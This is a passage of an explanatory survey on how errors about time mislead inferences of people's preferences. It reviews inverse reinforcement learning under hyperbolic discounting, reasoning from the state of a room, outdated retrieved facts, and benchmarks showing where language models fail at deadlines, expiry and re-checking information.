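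Experiments suggest that the kind of mistake matters a lot. *Human irrationality* (2021) simulated people who planned in various irrational ways, and compared an observer who knew which way with one who always assumed Boltzmann rationality. The loss from assuming the wrong kind of planning was much larger than the differences between one kind and another. In one case, a short-sighted person walked to a nearby reward because a better one was too many steps away for them to consider. The observer who assumed Boltzmann rationality concluded that the nearby reward was almost as good as the distant one, or better.

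An observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality can be wrong about β, which sets how often people make mistakes, and still rank all policies correctly. But an error in the discount factor can make the ranking wrong, and the factor is hard to determine, since published estimates of how steeply people discount vary widely.

The theorems rule out a general guarantee but don't show that errors in the inferred reward are typically large. In ordinary cases like A and B, those errors grow with the mistake in the model of time. This is only modestly reassuring when the mistake is big, such as assuming that someone doesn't discount at all or overlooking a deadline.

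### People whose plans change as time passes

So far each step of delay has reduced a reward by the same proportion, which is called exponential discounting. People often behave differently. Evans and colleagues give the example of someone who prefers $100 now to $110 tomorrow, but prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. When the thirtieth day comes, this person changes their mind and takes the $100. Hyperbolic discounting, which weights a reward t steps away by 1/(1 + kt), produces such reversals because the first day of delay reduces a reward by a much larger proportion than the thirty-first.

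Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, illustrate the consequences with a gym. Buying a membership is worth −1, exercising −16 and enjoying the benefits afterwards 30. With k = 1, the full plan looks worthwhile from home:

−1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1

Once the person is a member and could start exercising, the same plan is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so they would rather go home.

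The person's next step depends on how they handle their own inconsistency. A resolute person buys the membership and exercises, following the original plan. A naive person buys it, expecting to exercise, and then goes home. A sophisticated person foresees this and never buys it. All three have the same rewards and discounting. An observer who assumes consistent preferences could easily conclude that the first likes exercise, the second likes owning memberships and the third has no interest in fitness.

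Even if we know exactly how someone discounts, their behaviour may not tell us enough about their reward function. Skalse and Abate proved that, in nearly any environment that always ends within a fixed number of steps, different reward functions can produce identical behaviour in a hyperbolic discounter and yet have different optimal policies under exponential discounting. The exception is when both ways of discounting treat the first step of delay alike. Unlimited data about the person's behaviour would not settle which reward function is right. An assistant helping the naive gym member choose as a more consistent person would need other information, which it could get by asking them, for example.

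### Inferring wants, beliefs and impatience together

Evans and colleagues tried to avoid such misreadings by having their program infer several things at once. It considers possible people who differ in what they want, what they believe, how strongly they discount, whether they are naive or sophisticated, and how often they slip. Writing θ for one such combination, the program applies Bayes' rule:

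P(θ | actions) ∝ P(actions | θ) × P(θ)

To calculate how likely the actions are, it simulates how each possible person would plan. The value to them of an action a in state s, at a delay of d steps, is

EU(s, a, d) = U(s, a)/(1 + kd) + the expected value of what follows

where U is how much they want something before discounting and k is how strongly they discount. A naive planner assumes that their future self will weigh things up as they do today. A sophisticated planner knows that the future self will count from d = 0 again, and will therefore be more easily tempted.

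One simulated person sets out for a vegetarian café for lunch but goes into a doughnut shop on the way. Another takes a longer route to the café that avoids the doughnut shop. The program can explain the first person as naive and the second as sophisticated, with both preferring the café. For the first person, this explanation works only if the preference is too weak for them to resist the doughnuts.

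The researchers compared the program's conclusions with those of volunteers. When 120 people knew that the walker was well informed and had chosen the café before, they rated giving in to temptation, or avoiding it, as the best explanation. Another experiment used three lunches, two at the doughnut shop and one at the café. The program gave a probability of 0.59 that the walker preferred the café, and 54% of 50 volunteers also thought the walker preferred it. A version of the program without time inconsistency inferred that the walker preferred doughnuts.

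The agreement between 0.59 and 54% is less impressive given that the researchers report a margin of 7 percentage points for the human figure, so the volunteers may have been evenly split. Human judgment is also a doubtful standard, as Evans and colleagues recognise, because people can misread someone else in the same way.

Volunteers who knew nothing of the walker's earlier lunches or beliefs gave several explanations for the same route, such as that the walker didn't know a nearer doughnut shop was open, or liked the second shop better. The program also ranked these explanations above temptation, because temptation fits the route only if the two attractions are almost equally strong. The program reasonably reports several possibilities instead of committing to one, but it can only consider explanations that its designers included, so if they leave out deadlines, it will explain a rushed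 choice by something else.

People also learn from experience, so their early choices are a poorer guide to what they want. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) analyses an observer who watches someone still learning to act well. For two mathematical models of how a learner improves, it proves guarantees for some inference methods and shows that no guarantee is possible in other cases.

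### Why better data is not always enough

Different rewards can lead to the same choices. Researchers resolve some of this ambiguity by convention, fixing a reference point such as a reward of zero for doing nothing, as *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) explains. Watching someone in several environments can also help, since a person who wants B will pursue it differently when it is close, far away or about to run out.

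The ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann identified is harder to remove, because some planner can connect any behaviour with any reward function. Three such explanations fit everything a person ever does and are among the simplest available:

- The person wants nothing and just happens to act this way.
- The person wants to perform exactly the actions they perform, each for its own sake.
- The person wants to avoid exactly those actions, and always does the opposite of what they want.

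Applied to A and B, the second of these means that the person likes taking A when B is three steps away and likes taking B when it is one step away, with no impatience and no lasting preference between the items. The explanation most people would find sensible, that the person likes B and is somewhat impatient, is more complicated because it has to specify how impatient the person is. An observer who looks only for the shortest explanation will therefore tend to reject it.

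Acting on a wrong explanation can do serious harm. If an assistant assumes nothing about the planner, then for any policy it follows, some reward function fits the person's behaviour and makes that policy do at least half as badly as the worst possible case. Reward inference still isn't hopeless, as Armstrong and Mindermann say. It needs normative assumptions, here including some about how people treat delay, but these can be quite ordinary, such as that people don't usually want the opposite of what they pursue.

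### Inferring preferences from an unmarked carpet

An observer can learn about people without seeing them do anything. Jeon and colleagues mention shoes lined up by a front door, which show that somebody took the trouble to arrange them. The strength of such evidence depends on how long the person has had to disturb it.

Take a pale carpet with no marks on it. Suppose a careless occupant would mark it with probability 0.1 on any day, a careful one never would, and marks don't come out. An observer who starts at even odds calculates the probability that the occupant is careful after n days as

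1 / (1 + 0.9ⁿ)

That gives 0.53 after one day and 0.96 after thirty. If someone fitted the carpet yesterday but the observer thinks it has been there for a month, the observer will be almost sure of something they have hardly any evidence for.

Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, turned this kind of reasoning into an algorithm for robots. A robot arrives in a room in state s₀, after the occupant has been acting there for T steps. It doesn't know what they did, so it adds up the probabilities of all the pasts that could have led to the present:

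P(s₀ | θ) = Σ P(s₋ₜ, a₋ₜ, …, s₀, a₀ | θ), with t running from T down to 0

Here θ is what the occupant wants, and the sum covers every sequence of earlier states and actions that ends in s₀. The algorithm searches for the θ that makes the present state most likely. The sum is simple for the carpet, because the only past that leaves it clean is one in which nobody marked it on any day.

The researchers tested the algorithm in small simulated worlds, giving the robot an instruction that left out something the occupant cared about:

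- **Vase.** The instruction was to reach a door, and the direct route led through a vase. The vase was still intact although the occupant had been walking around the room, so the robot inferred that it mattered and went round it.
- **Train.** A toy train was moving around the room and would break if the robot stepped on it. The robot left it alone. A simpler method, which penalised any difference from the initial state, broke the train straight away to stop it from changing position.
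- **Batteries.** The train was running and one of two batteries had gone. The robot inferred that the occupant wanted the train to keep going and didn't mind using up batteries, so it put in the second one, even when its instruction mentioned only the door. Two methods designed to avoid side effects failed this version because they treated using the battery as damage.

The algorithm failed when the vase stood where the occupant would never have gone. An intact vase isn't evidence that the occupant cared about it if they had no chance to break it, so the robot walked through the vase. The robot did better when it didn't know where the occupant had started, because it then considered pasts in which the occupant might have knocked the vase over.

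Shah and colleagues also gave the algorithm the wrong value of T. When it assumed too short a past, it learned little, since one or two actions could serve many purposes. When it assumed too long a past, it still inferred what to avoid, because a vase that has survived for longer looks like stronger evidence of care, but it got worse at inferring what the occupant was trying to achieve. In another test world, the occupant had picked two apples and put them in a basket. If the algorithm assumed that this had taken 100 steps, it inferred that the occupant didn't care much about apples, since they could have picked many more.

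An example with invented figures shows how much elapsed time can change the inferred reward. Suppose a keen apple picker picks an apple on half of all days, and someone with little interest does so on 2% of days. If both types are equally likely beforehand, finding two apples in the basket after four days makes the probability that the picker is keen more than 0.99. Finding the same two apples after 100 days makes it practically zero.

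In these tests, a robot with the wrong T did, at worst, about as well as one that followed its instruction and inferred nothing. Shah and colleagues caution that this may not hold outside their small worlds, where they gave the robot the correct transition probabilities and a list of relevant features. People in real homes pursue plans that take months, and a robot that assumes too short a past might see only part of a plan and infer the wrong goal.

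## Expired and outdated facts

An observer who misjudges how long soup keeps can also misjudge the person who left it in the fridge. Most of what an assistant knows about someone's circumstances can go out of date, in one of three ways:

- A stated end date passes. A job offer lapses at midnight, or a travel pass runs out on 31 December. Checking this means comparing two dates.
- A typical lifespan runs out. Nobody puts an end date on "I have a cold" or on leftover soup, so a reader has to estimate from experience how long such things last.
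- A newer fact replaces the old one. A phone number works until its owner changes it. Knowing how long people usually keep a number helps a little, but only newer information settles the matter.

The three can overlap. A passport has a printed end date, but stops being valid sooner if its owner reports it lost.

It can be hard to tell whether a new fact replaces an old one or adds to it. Database designers handle this with a rule called a temporal functional dependency, which specifies which facts can have only one value at a time. *Harnessing Temporal Databases for Systematic Evaluation of Factual Time-Sensitive Question-Answering in LLMs* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses this rule to write test questions. A country has one president at a time, so a new president's term can't overlap with the last one's. Most people have one home address, and a new one replaces the old. But someone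 who mentions a new favourite restaurant may well still like the previous one. An assistant that treats restaurants like addresses will discard preferences that the person still has.

### When something was true and when someone recorded it

A database can attach two times to a fact. Valid time is the period during which the fact was true, and transaction time is when the database recorded it. Suppose a user moves to a new flat on 1 March but doesn't tell their assistant until 20 March. On 10 March, the assistant sends a parcel to the old flat because its record still shows that address. Both times are needed to reconstruct what happened, since transaction times alone would misdate the move to 20 March, and valid times alone wouldn't show that the record was out of date when the parcel was sent.

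The second kind of date also matters when judging people, as with the person who heads for a closed noodle shop. A friend who posts a birthday card to the old flat on 10 March isn't careless if they only heard about the move on 20 March.

The date on a document is usually when someone wrote or last edited it, so it doesn't establish whether the facts are still true. A web page edited yesterday may list last year's opening hours, and a page last edited in 2015 may still give the correct height of a mountain.

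### Two kinds of date on food

Even a date printed on a food label can be hard to interpret. In the UK and the EU, a use-by date appears on food that can quickly become dangerous, such as fresh meat, and people should not eat the food after that date even if it looks and smells fine. A best-before date is about quality, so biscuits may be less crisp after it but are normally still safe.

Throwing food away therefore means different things depending on the label. The observer again wants to know whether someone is careless about waste or averse to it, and starts at even odds. The figures below are invented.

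| What the person threw away | Chance of discarding if careless | Chance of discarding if averse | Resulting probability of "careless" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food a day past its use-by date | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.51 |
| Food a day past its best-before date | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.82 |

An observer who treats every date on food as a safety limit will miss the evidence in the second row, while one who treats them all as suggestions will think people are careless when they are following safety advice.

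The person may also misunderstand the labels. Suppose half of waste-averse people think a best-before date is a safety warning, and so throw away 95% of the food that passes it. Waste-averse people as a group then throw away 57.5% of such food, and the probability that this person is careless falls from 0.82 to 0.61.

Storage matters as well. Someone who eats chicken a month after its use-by date seems reckless, unless they froze it before the date and cooked it soon after it thawed.

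### Four older tests

Researchers have mostly tested temporal common sense by asking about it directly. MC-TACO, the 2019 test set Zhou and colleagues built around their five kinds of knowledge, has 1,893 questions. Each comes with a sentence of context and several candidate answers to mark as likely or unlikely. One question is how long a company chairman spoke. Thirty minutes and one hour are likely, while twenty seconds and nine hours are not. BERT, a leading language model of the time, marked both one hour and nine hours as likely. The best version of BERT marked every candidate correctly for 42.7% of questions, while a human expert scored 75.8% on a sample of 100.

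Three later tests cover more kinds of temporal reasoning. TimeDial (2021) removes a time expression from an everyday conversation, and the model picks the options that could fill the gap. TRAM (2024) combines ten datasets on topics such as order, frequency, duration and date arithmetic. Test of Time (2024) has one part on date arithmetic, scheduling and time zones, and another on the order of events. The second part uses synthetic facts so that models can't rely on memory.

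*When 1+1 ≠ 2* (2026) reran these three tests, though not MC-TACO, on seven small models. Three of them scored as follows (in per cent):

| Model | TimeDial | TRAM, multiple choice | TRAM, short answers | Test of Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 92.9 | 95.2 | 67.0 | 66.9 |
| GPT-5 nano | 85.9 | 89.4 | 43.6 | 32.0 |
| Phi-4 (14 billion parameters) | 89.4 | 50.6 | 29.3 | 27.4 |

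The low scores on Test of Time are partly due to the scoring program, which marks an answer wrong if it can't parse the format. In *BeDiscovER* (Li and Carenini, 2025), GPT-5-mini scored 88.2% on the arithmetic part alone, compared with 54.2% for GPT-4 in 2024. GPT-5-mini did worse at ordering events in news articles, scoring 43.4 and 36.7 out of 100 on two datasets, while the best systems trained for the task scored 70.2 and 57.9. The strongest models of late 2026 probably do better on all of these tests.

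Models that get better at mathematics do not necessarily get better at reasoning about time. Abbood and colleagues trained small models on hard maths and logic questions that had nothing to do with time. The models improved at quantitative and logical reasoning, but their accuracy on questions about time stayed the same.

### Asking whether a sentence still holds

Knowing how long a speech usually lasts helps in judging whether the chairman is still speaking. In 2023, Hosokawa, Jatowt and Sugiyama devised a task that tests this kind of judgment more directly. As Wenzel and Jatowt describe it, a model reads a statement and a later sentence, then decides whether the later sentence supports the statement still being valid, invalidates it, or leaves its validity unclear. "She takes her seat on the train", for example, would invalidate "She is waiting on the platform". The 10,659 examples come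 from image captions, which tend to stay true for only seconds.

Wenzel and Jatowt's own task asks whether new information changes how long a statement holds. They define the end of a statement's validity as the latest time at which it is still true:

TV_d(s) = max { t ≥ t_s : TV(s, t) = true }

Here t_s is the time when the author wrote the statement. The model has to predict whether a second sentence moves that end point earlier, later or not at all. The second sentence might report a change in when something happens, as when a flight is delayed, or in how long it takes, as when a plane has to divert in mid-air. The dataset has 5,055 examples based on 1,685 Twitter posts.

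The labelling of the dataset also shows how vague typical lifespans are. Two people read each post and either chose one of eleven time bands, from less than a minute to more than a month, or marked it as not time-sensitive. They disagreed on 1,558 of 2,996 posts (52%), and a third person voted on those. Many of these disagreements may have been small, because some of the bands are narrow. Still, they support using a gradually changing probability, as in *Chronocept*, rather than a single expiry time.

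### Newer facts and older ones

Replacement is harder to test, because the correct answers keep changing. *It's High Time* (Piryani, Abdallah and colleagues, 2025), a survey of question answering about time, reports that most datasets are fixed snapshots, so their answers go out of date. Updating them by hand is expensive. Kim and colleagues report that RealTimeQA, which drew its questions from weekly news, stopped its updates because of the expense.

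One solution is to generate questions from databases that store a start and end date for each fact. A program picks facts that can have only one value at a time, adds one of 13 time relations, such as "before" or "during", and has GPT-4o turn the result into an ordinary question. When the database changes, so do the questions and answers.

Kim and colleagues tested eight models released between 2022 and 2024. On questions about current facts from Wikipedia, the models answered correctly 56.9% of the time on average, but got both the answer and the dates right only 35.2% of the time. For example, one model correctly named the king of Sweden but got the start of his reign wrong. On questions about same-sex marriage laws, the average fell from 83.5% to 40.7% when the dates also had to be right. Another model judged the dates and agreed with a manual check 91.1% of the time, so some of the gap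 may be scoring error.

The models also tended to do better with conditions on when something started than with conditions on when it ended, even with the relevant database rows in the prompt. This suggests they may struggle to judge whether a fact has expired, which depends on when it ended.

Many assistants avoid relying on memory by searching a collection of documents and adding the most relevant passages to the prompt, which is called retrieval-augmented generation. This helps only if the passages are current. In *HoH*, Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025) measured what happens when some are outdated. They compared monthly copies of Wikipedia from June to November 2024, found sentences in which a fact had changed, and generated 96,124 questions, each with a current answer and at least one outdated one. They gave the models the current date and each document's last-modified date, and told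 them to prioritize the newest information.

The table shows the percentages of right and wrong answers when the prompt contained three passages, one with the current answer. The remaining responses were some form of "I don't know."

| Model | Other two passages irrelevant: right / wrong | One irrelevant, one outdated: right / wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 93.0 / 4.3 | 81.1 / 14.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 89.4 / 4.9 | 66.9 / 18.7 |
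| Qwen 2.5 7B | 77.2 / 4.1 | 54.5 / 19.9 |

Replacing one irrelevant passage with an outdated one made each model give at least three times as many wrong answers, even though the correct answer was still among the passages. The models often gave confident wrong answers when the search found only outdated passages, but more often said they didn't know when it found neither current nor outdated ones.

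No simple fix worked for every model. Llama 3.1 70B got 88.4% right when the newest passage was listed first, compared with 73.5% when the oldest was. Qwen 2.5 7B did much worse with the newest first, getting 41.4% right compared with 63.9%.

Favouring recent documents in the search cut the share of searches with an outdated document in the top five results from 88% to 50%, but it also cut the share with a current one from 87% to 70%. One would expect this if a document's age is only a rough guide to whether its contents are still true.

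These models are small and old by the standards of late 2026, so the percentages probably overstate the problem for the best current systems. The outdated passages were also earlier versions of the same articles, so they are unusually similar to the current ones. Outdated information on the open web is more varied and could be easier or harder to spot.

### The year a model assumes

When nobody states the date, a model has to rely on a year from its training to judge which facts are current. Van Adrichem and colleagues, whose grammar test found an implied year close to the end of the training data, also asked models directly what year it was. A small version of the open model OLMo 2, whose training data ran to 2023, gave widely varying answers that averaged 2011 before it was trained to follow instructions. After training on example conversations, it consistently answered 2023.

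The researchers then repeated that training with every year in the conversations moved forward by 200, and the model output 2223. So the year a chatbot gives depends heavily on the dates in its example conversations. For many users, those dates will be at least a year old, because people keep using models long after developers collect the data.

One remedy is to put the date in the system prompt, which works for some models. Qwen 3.5 models with at least 4 billion parameters always answered with the year they were given, but Gemma 3 27B did so for only 29.6% of years. The test covered every year from 1900 to 2250, including some that a model might reasonably treat as implausible.

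Models can also adjust other judgments when told what year it is. Zhang and Rayz (2025), in *Temporal Understanding Under Deictic Frame of Reference*, gave four models a current year and asked them to rate how close events were to it. The ratings peaked at the stated year and fell on both sides, though some models' ratings became erratic for events more than 50 years away.

### Which errors mislead an observer about a person

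An error does more damage when it changes the circumstances in which the person seems to have acted, and when it repeatedly biases inferences about their values in the same direction.

A wrong reference time is the most harmful error on both counts. In December 2026, a model that assumes it is still 2024 will repeat the spoiled-milk mistake with everything that has expired since 2024. Someone who renews a passport that expires in January 2027 will seem absurdly anxious to it. Watching the person for longer won't correct the error, because every judgment about expiry is shifted in the same direction.

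An outdated fact can also distort an inference about what someone values, but only if it bears on what the person did. Models may prefer an old fact because there is more text about it. A president who served for eight years appears in far more sentences than one who took office last month, and old copies of a web page can stay online after the page changes. One method assigns a date to a model by finding which past version of Wikipedia's articles the model predicts best. In van Adrichem and colleagues' results, this method dated Llama 3.1 8B to May 2019, more than four years before the end of its training data. Across 13 models, the dates were 2.7 years too early on average. These results show that older text can strongly influence a model's predictions, but they concern wording and don't prove that models choose old facts over new ones.

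If a café doubles its prices and a regular customer stops going, a model that knows only the old prices may conclude that the customer no longer likes the coffee. It would make the same mistake about every customer who left because of the prices. An outdated name for the café's owner would probably not affect this inference.

A correct fact with a wrong date is usually harmless when the question is about the present. If an assistant knows that a user works night shifts, it can suggest breakfast at six in the evening even if it has the wrong start year for the job. The date matters when the assistant interprets the past. If the user started the job in 2025 and the assistant thinks it was 2020, it will attribute the user's late nights in 2023 to work and miss that the user liked staying up.

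Some mistakes in calendar arithmetic are tiny, such as forgetting that one minute after 1:59 a.m. is 3:00 a.m. on the night the clocks go forward. *When 1+1 ≠ 2* tested such cases with 500 realistic questions, of which GPT-5 nano answered 73.2% correctly and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite 57.8%. Errors this small rarely change what an observer concludes about someone. Suppose people throw food away at a steady rate from two weeks before its expiry date to two weeks after. In about 1 case in 28, an observer who is one day out will be wrong about whether the food had expired. An observer who is a year behind will be wrong in half of all cases, because all the expired food will seem to be in date.

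Small errors matter near a deadline or when they recur. Nepal is 5 hours and 45 minutes ahead of UTC, the world's reference clock. If someone in Kathmandu writes to an assistant at nine every morning, and the assistant reads the UTC timestamps as local time, it will see messages at 3:15 a.m. and may conclude that the user has insomnia.

Sometimes a model seems to skip the arithmetic. Kim and colleagues asked which US president's term ended exactly half a year before 20 January 2001. No president's term did, but one model answered Bill Clinton, whose term ended on 20 January 2001. It had apparently matched the date and ignored the half year. A model that makes the same mistake with a user's plans could treat "two weeks before the wedding" as the wedding day.

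### Why direct questions overstate the skill

A question such as "How long did the chairman speak?" is explicitly about duration, but real requests seldom indicate that time matters. Someone who asks for dinner ideas doesn't add that the chicken on their saved shopping list is now three weeks old, so the model has to infer that the list's age matters.

A model can know a fact, such as a city's time zone, and still not use it without a reminder. In *Around the World in 24 Hours*, Holtermann, Röttger and Lauscher (2025) gave eight open models the date and time in one city and asked them about times there and elsewhere. Llama 3 70B was almost always right about what the time would be in the same city in a few hours, but it was right only 56.1% of the time about the current time in another city. Yet the models generally knew the cities' time zones when the researchers asked for them directly.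 Adding the time zones to the prompt improved the answers, mostly for cities whose time zones the models already knew.

Kim and colleagues saw a similar effect with questions that take several steps, such as who led the host country during a particular Olympic Games. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised GPT-4's accuracy from 67.2% to 92.4% and helped five of the other seven models. Many current models reason in steps by default, which should help more when something in the request prompts reasoning about the date.

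A model may still rely on a passage it has recognised as outdated. Ouyang and colleagues checked separately whether models could identify current and outdated passages. Llama 3.1 70B answered 4.2% of the questions wrongly when it classified both passages correctly, but 35.9% when it classified only the outdated one correctly. In the second case, it seems to have had no fact it classified as current to replace the old one, and often answered anyway.

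## Elapsed time and passed deadlines

A recorded share price goes out of date within minutes, and a weather report becomes less reliable over hours. A dental appointment goes out of date when its scheduled time passes, and it hardly matters how long ago it was booked. An appointment made two days ago for yesterday is out of date, even though one made three months ago for tomorrow is still current.

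### When to check again

An assistant with information that may have changed can act on it straight away or check first, by looking it up or asking the user. Let p be the chance that the information has changed, L the cost of acting on it if it has, and c the cost of checking. Acting without checking costs pL on average, and checking costs c, so checking is worthwhile when

p > c / L

For things that age gradually, p rises with elapsed time. If they change at a steady rate, a half-life describes how fast: it is the time after which there is a 50% chance that the information has changed. With a half-life of h, the chance after time t is

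p = 1 − 2^(−t/h)

The table shows how long an assistant can wait before a check becomes worthwhile.

| Cost of an error compared with a check | Half-life of 30 days | Half-life of 1 day |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 30 days | 1 day |
| 5 times | 10 days | 8 hours |
| 50 times | 21 hours | 42 minutes |

For an appointment, p stays low until the date and then jumps. Suppose there is a 3% chance that the clinic has moved the visit. Phoning to confirm is worthwhile if turning up on the wrong day would be more than 33 times as much trouble as the call. Once the date has passed, "the user has an appointment coming up" is almost certainly false, so an assistant should ask before acting on it, even if a mistake would be only slightly more trouble than the question.

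The rule assumes that a check always gives the right answer and always has the same downside. Near a deadline the downside is greater, because every minute spent checking leaves one less minute to act.

How much an error matters depends on the person. An outdated bus timetable is a nuisance to someone meeting a friend and a serious problem for someone on the way to a job interview. So an assistant needs some idea of what the user cares about to decide when to check. An observer can also infer what someone cares about from how often they check. Someone who looks up a fact again after one day, when its half-life is 30 days, is behaving as if an error would be at least 44 times as bad as having to check. If the half-life is really one day, the same behaviour implies only that an error would be at least twice as bad. An observer who doesn't realise how quickly the fact changes will therefore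 think an ordinarily careful person is anxious.

### Do models check when people would?

*Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* compares how models and people decide whether to check information again. Its dataset, TicToc, has 1,864 synthetic conversations in 76 scenarios. In each, the assistant has already used a software tool, for example to look up a price or book a room. After a gap, the user asks something that the earlier result would answer if nothing had changed, and the assistant either replies from that result or uses the tool again. The researchers made three versions of every conversation, differing only in the length of the gap.

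| How fast things change | Example | Scenarios | Average gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowly | Airline baggage rules | 29 | 3 minutes, 3 days, 3 months |
| Moderately | Hotel availability | 25 | 3 minutes, 3 hours, 3 days |
| Quickly | Share prices | 22 | 3 seconds, 3 minutes, 3 hours |

At least five people rated each of the resulting 5,592 samples on a scale of 0 (answer directly), 1 (lean towards answering directly), 2 (lean towards using the tool) and 3 (use the tool). The researchers dropped every sample with an average between 0.5 and 2.5 as too uncertain, which left 3,016. One sentence in the paper reverses the cut-offs, assigning averages below 0.5 to the group where people wanted the tool used. This looks like a wording error, since an appendix confirms that 0 means a direct answer.

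People preferred a direct answer in 1,904 of the remaining samples, so a model that never used the tool would agree with them 63% of the time. The researchers therefore used a balanced score, which averages how often a model used the tool when people wanted it to and how often it refrained when they didn't. A model that never uses the tool gets 0% on the first measure and 100% on the second, for a score of 50%. A model that always uses it also scores 50%.

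Without timestamps, the best of the 18 models scored just above 55%, and with them none passed 65%. Stating the elapsed time added at most about 4 percentage points, so trouble subtracting timestamps explains little of the failure. The models did about equally badly in slow and fast scenarios. These were also the easy cases, on which people largely agreed.

The written reasoning of six Qwen3 models suggests that they rarely considered the time. Fewer than 4% of their reasoning traces contained a timestamp, and at most 16% contained any time-related word, such as "hour" or "date". Reasoning before answering made little or no difference to their scores. Some models also acted against the conclusions of their reasoning. In a quarter of all samples, the 1.7-billion-parameter model decided to answer directly but then used the tool anyway, compared with about 2% for the three largest models.

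Models did use the tool more often in longer conversations, even among conversations with similar gaps, whether around three minutes or around three days. They seem to have treated the number of messages as a rough measure of how old the information was. That would mislead them when a user sends twenty messages in ten minutes, or two messages a month apart.

Telling models to be aware of the elapsed time had almost no effect. Giving them rules with worked examples helped the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini considerably, but did little for most other models. The training mentioned earlier, which used human preferences from 50 scenarios, worked much better. All five models improved greatly on the other 26 scenarios, so they had learned more than a list of things that change quickly.

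The models in this study date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. The score compares each decision with one averaged human judgment, so it can't show whether a model would check sooner for the person on the way to an interview than for the one meeting a friend.

An assistant that makes either type of error misjudges what the user wants. Quoting a three-hour-old share price to someone about to sell treats them as if they care more about speed than accuracy. Looking up the baggage rules again after three minutes makes the user wait for reassurance they didn't ask for.

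### Returning after the date has passed

There is room to disagree about when to check on a gradual change, but there shouldn't be once an appointment has passed. Su and colleagues, whose check-up example appeared earlier, collected 940 responses from five models to see whether advice changes when only the date does. Their scenarios covered up to 19 kinds of event, including visa interviews, thesis defences and kindergarten admissions. They kept the earlier conversation and saved notes the same and set the clock to 15 days or 1 day before the event, or to 30 or 120 days after it.

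Four of the five models answered at least 69 of 70 direct questions about dates correctly and nearly always consulted the clock when the request gave no date. The fifth, qwen3-vl-plus, almost never consulted it and treated the past event as upcoming in 25 of 26 answers. But models that had read the clock still made this mistake in 42 of 92 cases.

Four of the models show their reasoning, and the researchers examined 346 answers these models gave after the event. In 342 of them, the reasoning stated that the date had passed. In 116 of those 342, the answer still prepared the user for the event. In one case, the reasoning stated that 6 May was over, but the model's answer was to copy down the details for 6 May and try again tomorrow.

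The models differed greatly here too. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.5-397B-A17B produced 111 of those 116 contradictory answers, Tencent's hy3 produced the other five, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash produced none.

The saved notes may have encouraged the mistake. They included the user's old plan to rest "tonight" and prepare more the next day, and a model could easily attach those words to the new date. A longer absence didn't reduce errors either. When the model was given a clock reading in the conversation, errors rose from 18 of 93 after 30 days to 30 of 93 after 120 days. A person would presumably find it more obvious after four months that the appointment was over.

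The researchers compared several ways of supplying the date, using the same models and events each time.

| Information supplied | Matched pairs | Errors with only a clock to consult | Errors with this information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current date in the request | 118 | 71 | 28 |
| Clock reading already in the conversation | 124 | 73 | 32 |
| Note saying whether the event date had passed | 123 | 73 | 0 |

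Models also made no errors in the 69 answers where the user asked for advice "as of" a named date after the event. They could apply the date when it was part of the task, but often failed to do so when it was only background information.

An assistant that makes this error helps the user with a goal that has lapsed. If it recommends an early night and no dinner on 5 June, it assumes that the user still wants to prepare for a test that was due a month ago. The opposite error is to assume that the test took place. Many answers seemed to assume this once the note had ruled out treating the test as upcoming. A user who took the test may want help understanding the results, while one who missed it may want to book another appointment. If the clinic moved the test to 6 June, the fasting advice is still right. The record is consistent with all three possibilities, so the assistant should find out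 which applies before it treats the goal as achieved.

However, a question alone may not be enough. Of 47 answers that avoided treating the event as upcoming, the automated judge rejected six because they only asked which event the user meant and gave no advice for the evening.

These results come from synthetic conversations in Chinese, with one scenario for each kind of event. Language models graded the answers, though a second judge agreed with the first on 366 of 379 answers about whether the event was still to come. When the researchers repeated 48 of the tests, the verdict on that question was the same in every run for 35 of them and varied for the rest. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to how often real users get such advice, but the effect of the note is too large and consistent to be explained by a chance choice of wording.

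In *ChronoState*, Siavoshian, Ramadan and colleagues (2026) recommend using ordinary software for simple expiry checks because they consider it more transparent and reliable. They also trained a small model to make such decisions. With the elapsed time in its prompt, the model chose the right action in 98.9% of cases involving deadlines, expired data and abandoned sessions. A version that received the elapsed time as a number fed directly into its internal calculations scored 93.1%. Its accuracy fell to 33% when the researchers gave it the wrong elapsed times, because it relied on the times it was given. A trained model therefore still needs software to supply the correct elapsed time.

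### Recognising urgency

Before a deadline passes, an assistant may act as if it had plenty of time. *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar, 2026) tested this by having two copies of a model negotiate a job offer. One played the hiring manager and the other the candidate, and they had 240, 300 or 360 seconds to agree on terms such as salary, holidays and a start date. To imitate conversation, the software deducted speaking time at 150 words a minute, and both sides knew this.

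With GPT-5.1-chat-latest, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, the negotiators reached a deal in 4% of 300 attempts when they were told the time limit only at the start, and in 32% when every message also stated how many seconds were left. The offers were about equally good in both conditions, but the odds that the other side would accept one were more than six times higher with the countdown.

The model was able to negotiate, since it reached a deal at least 98% of the time when the limit was a number of turns instead of seconds, even with only five turns. In the timed version, the negotiators took roughly 45 seconds a turn, so the shortest limit also allowed about five turns. They seem to have used up the time because they didn't convert seconds into turns, or didn't act on the result. Sehgal and colleagues note that the comparison isn't exact, because a turn limit also removes any reason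 to keep messages short.

Telling the model exactly how many seconds remained helped it reach deals, but telling it in every message that the deadline was approaching, with no figure, helped more. The model often failed to infer time pressure on its own, although it could respond when the pressure was stated in the conversation.

Follow-up experiments in May 2026 tested two other remedies on three models. The table shows the percentage of negotiations that ended in a deal when the model was told the time limit once, when it was also told to keep track of time on its own, and when it saw a countdown.

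| Model | Limit stated once | Told to track time | Countdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-chat-latest | 1.7 | 35.7 | 23.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 43.3 | 55.7 | 70.3 |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.3 | 14.3 | 35.3 |

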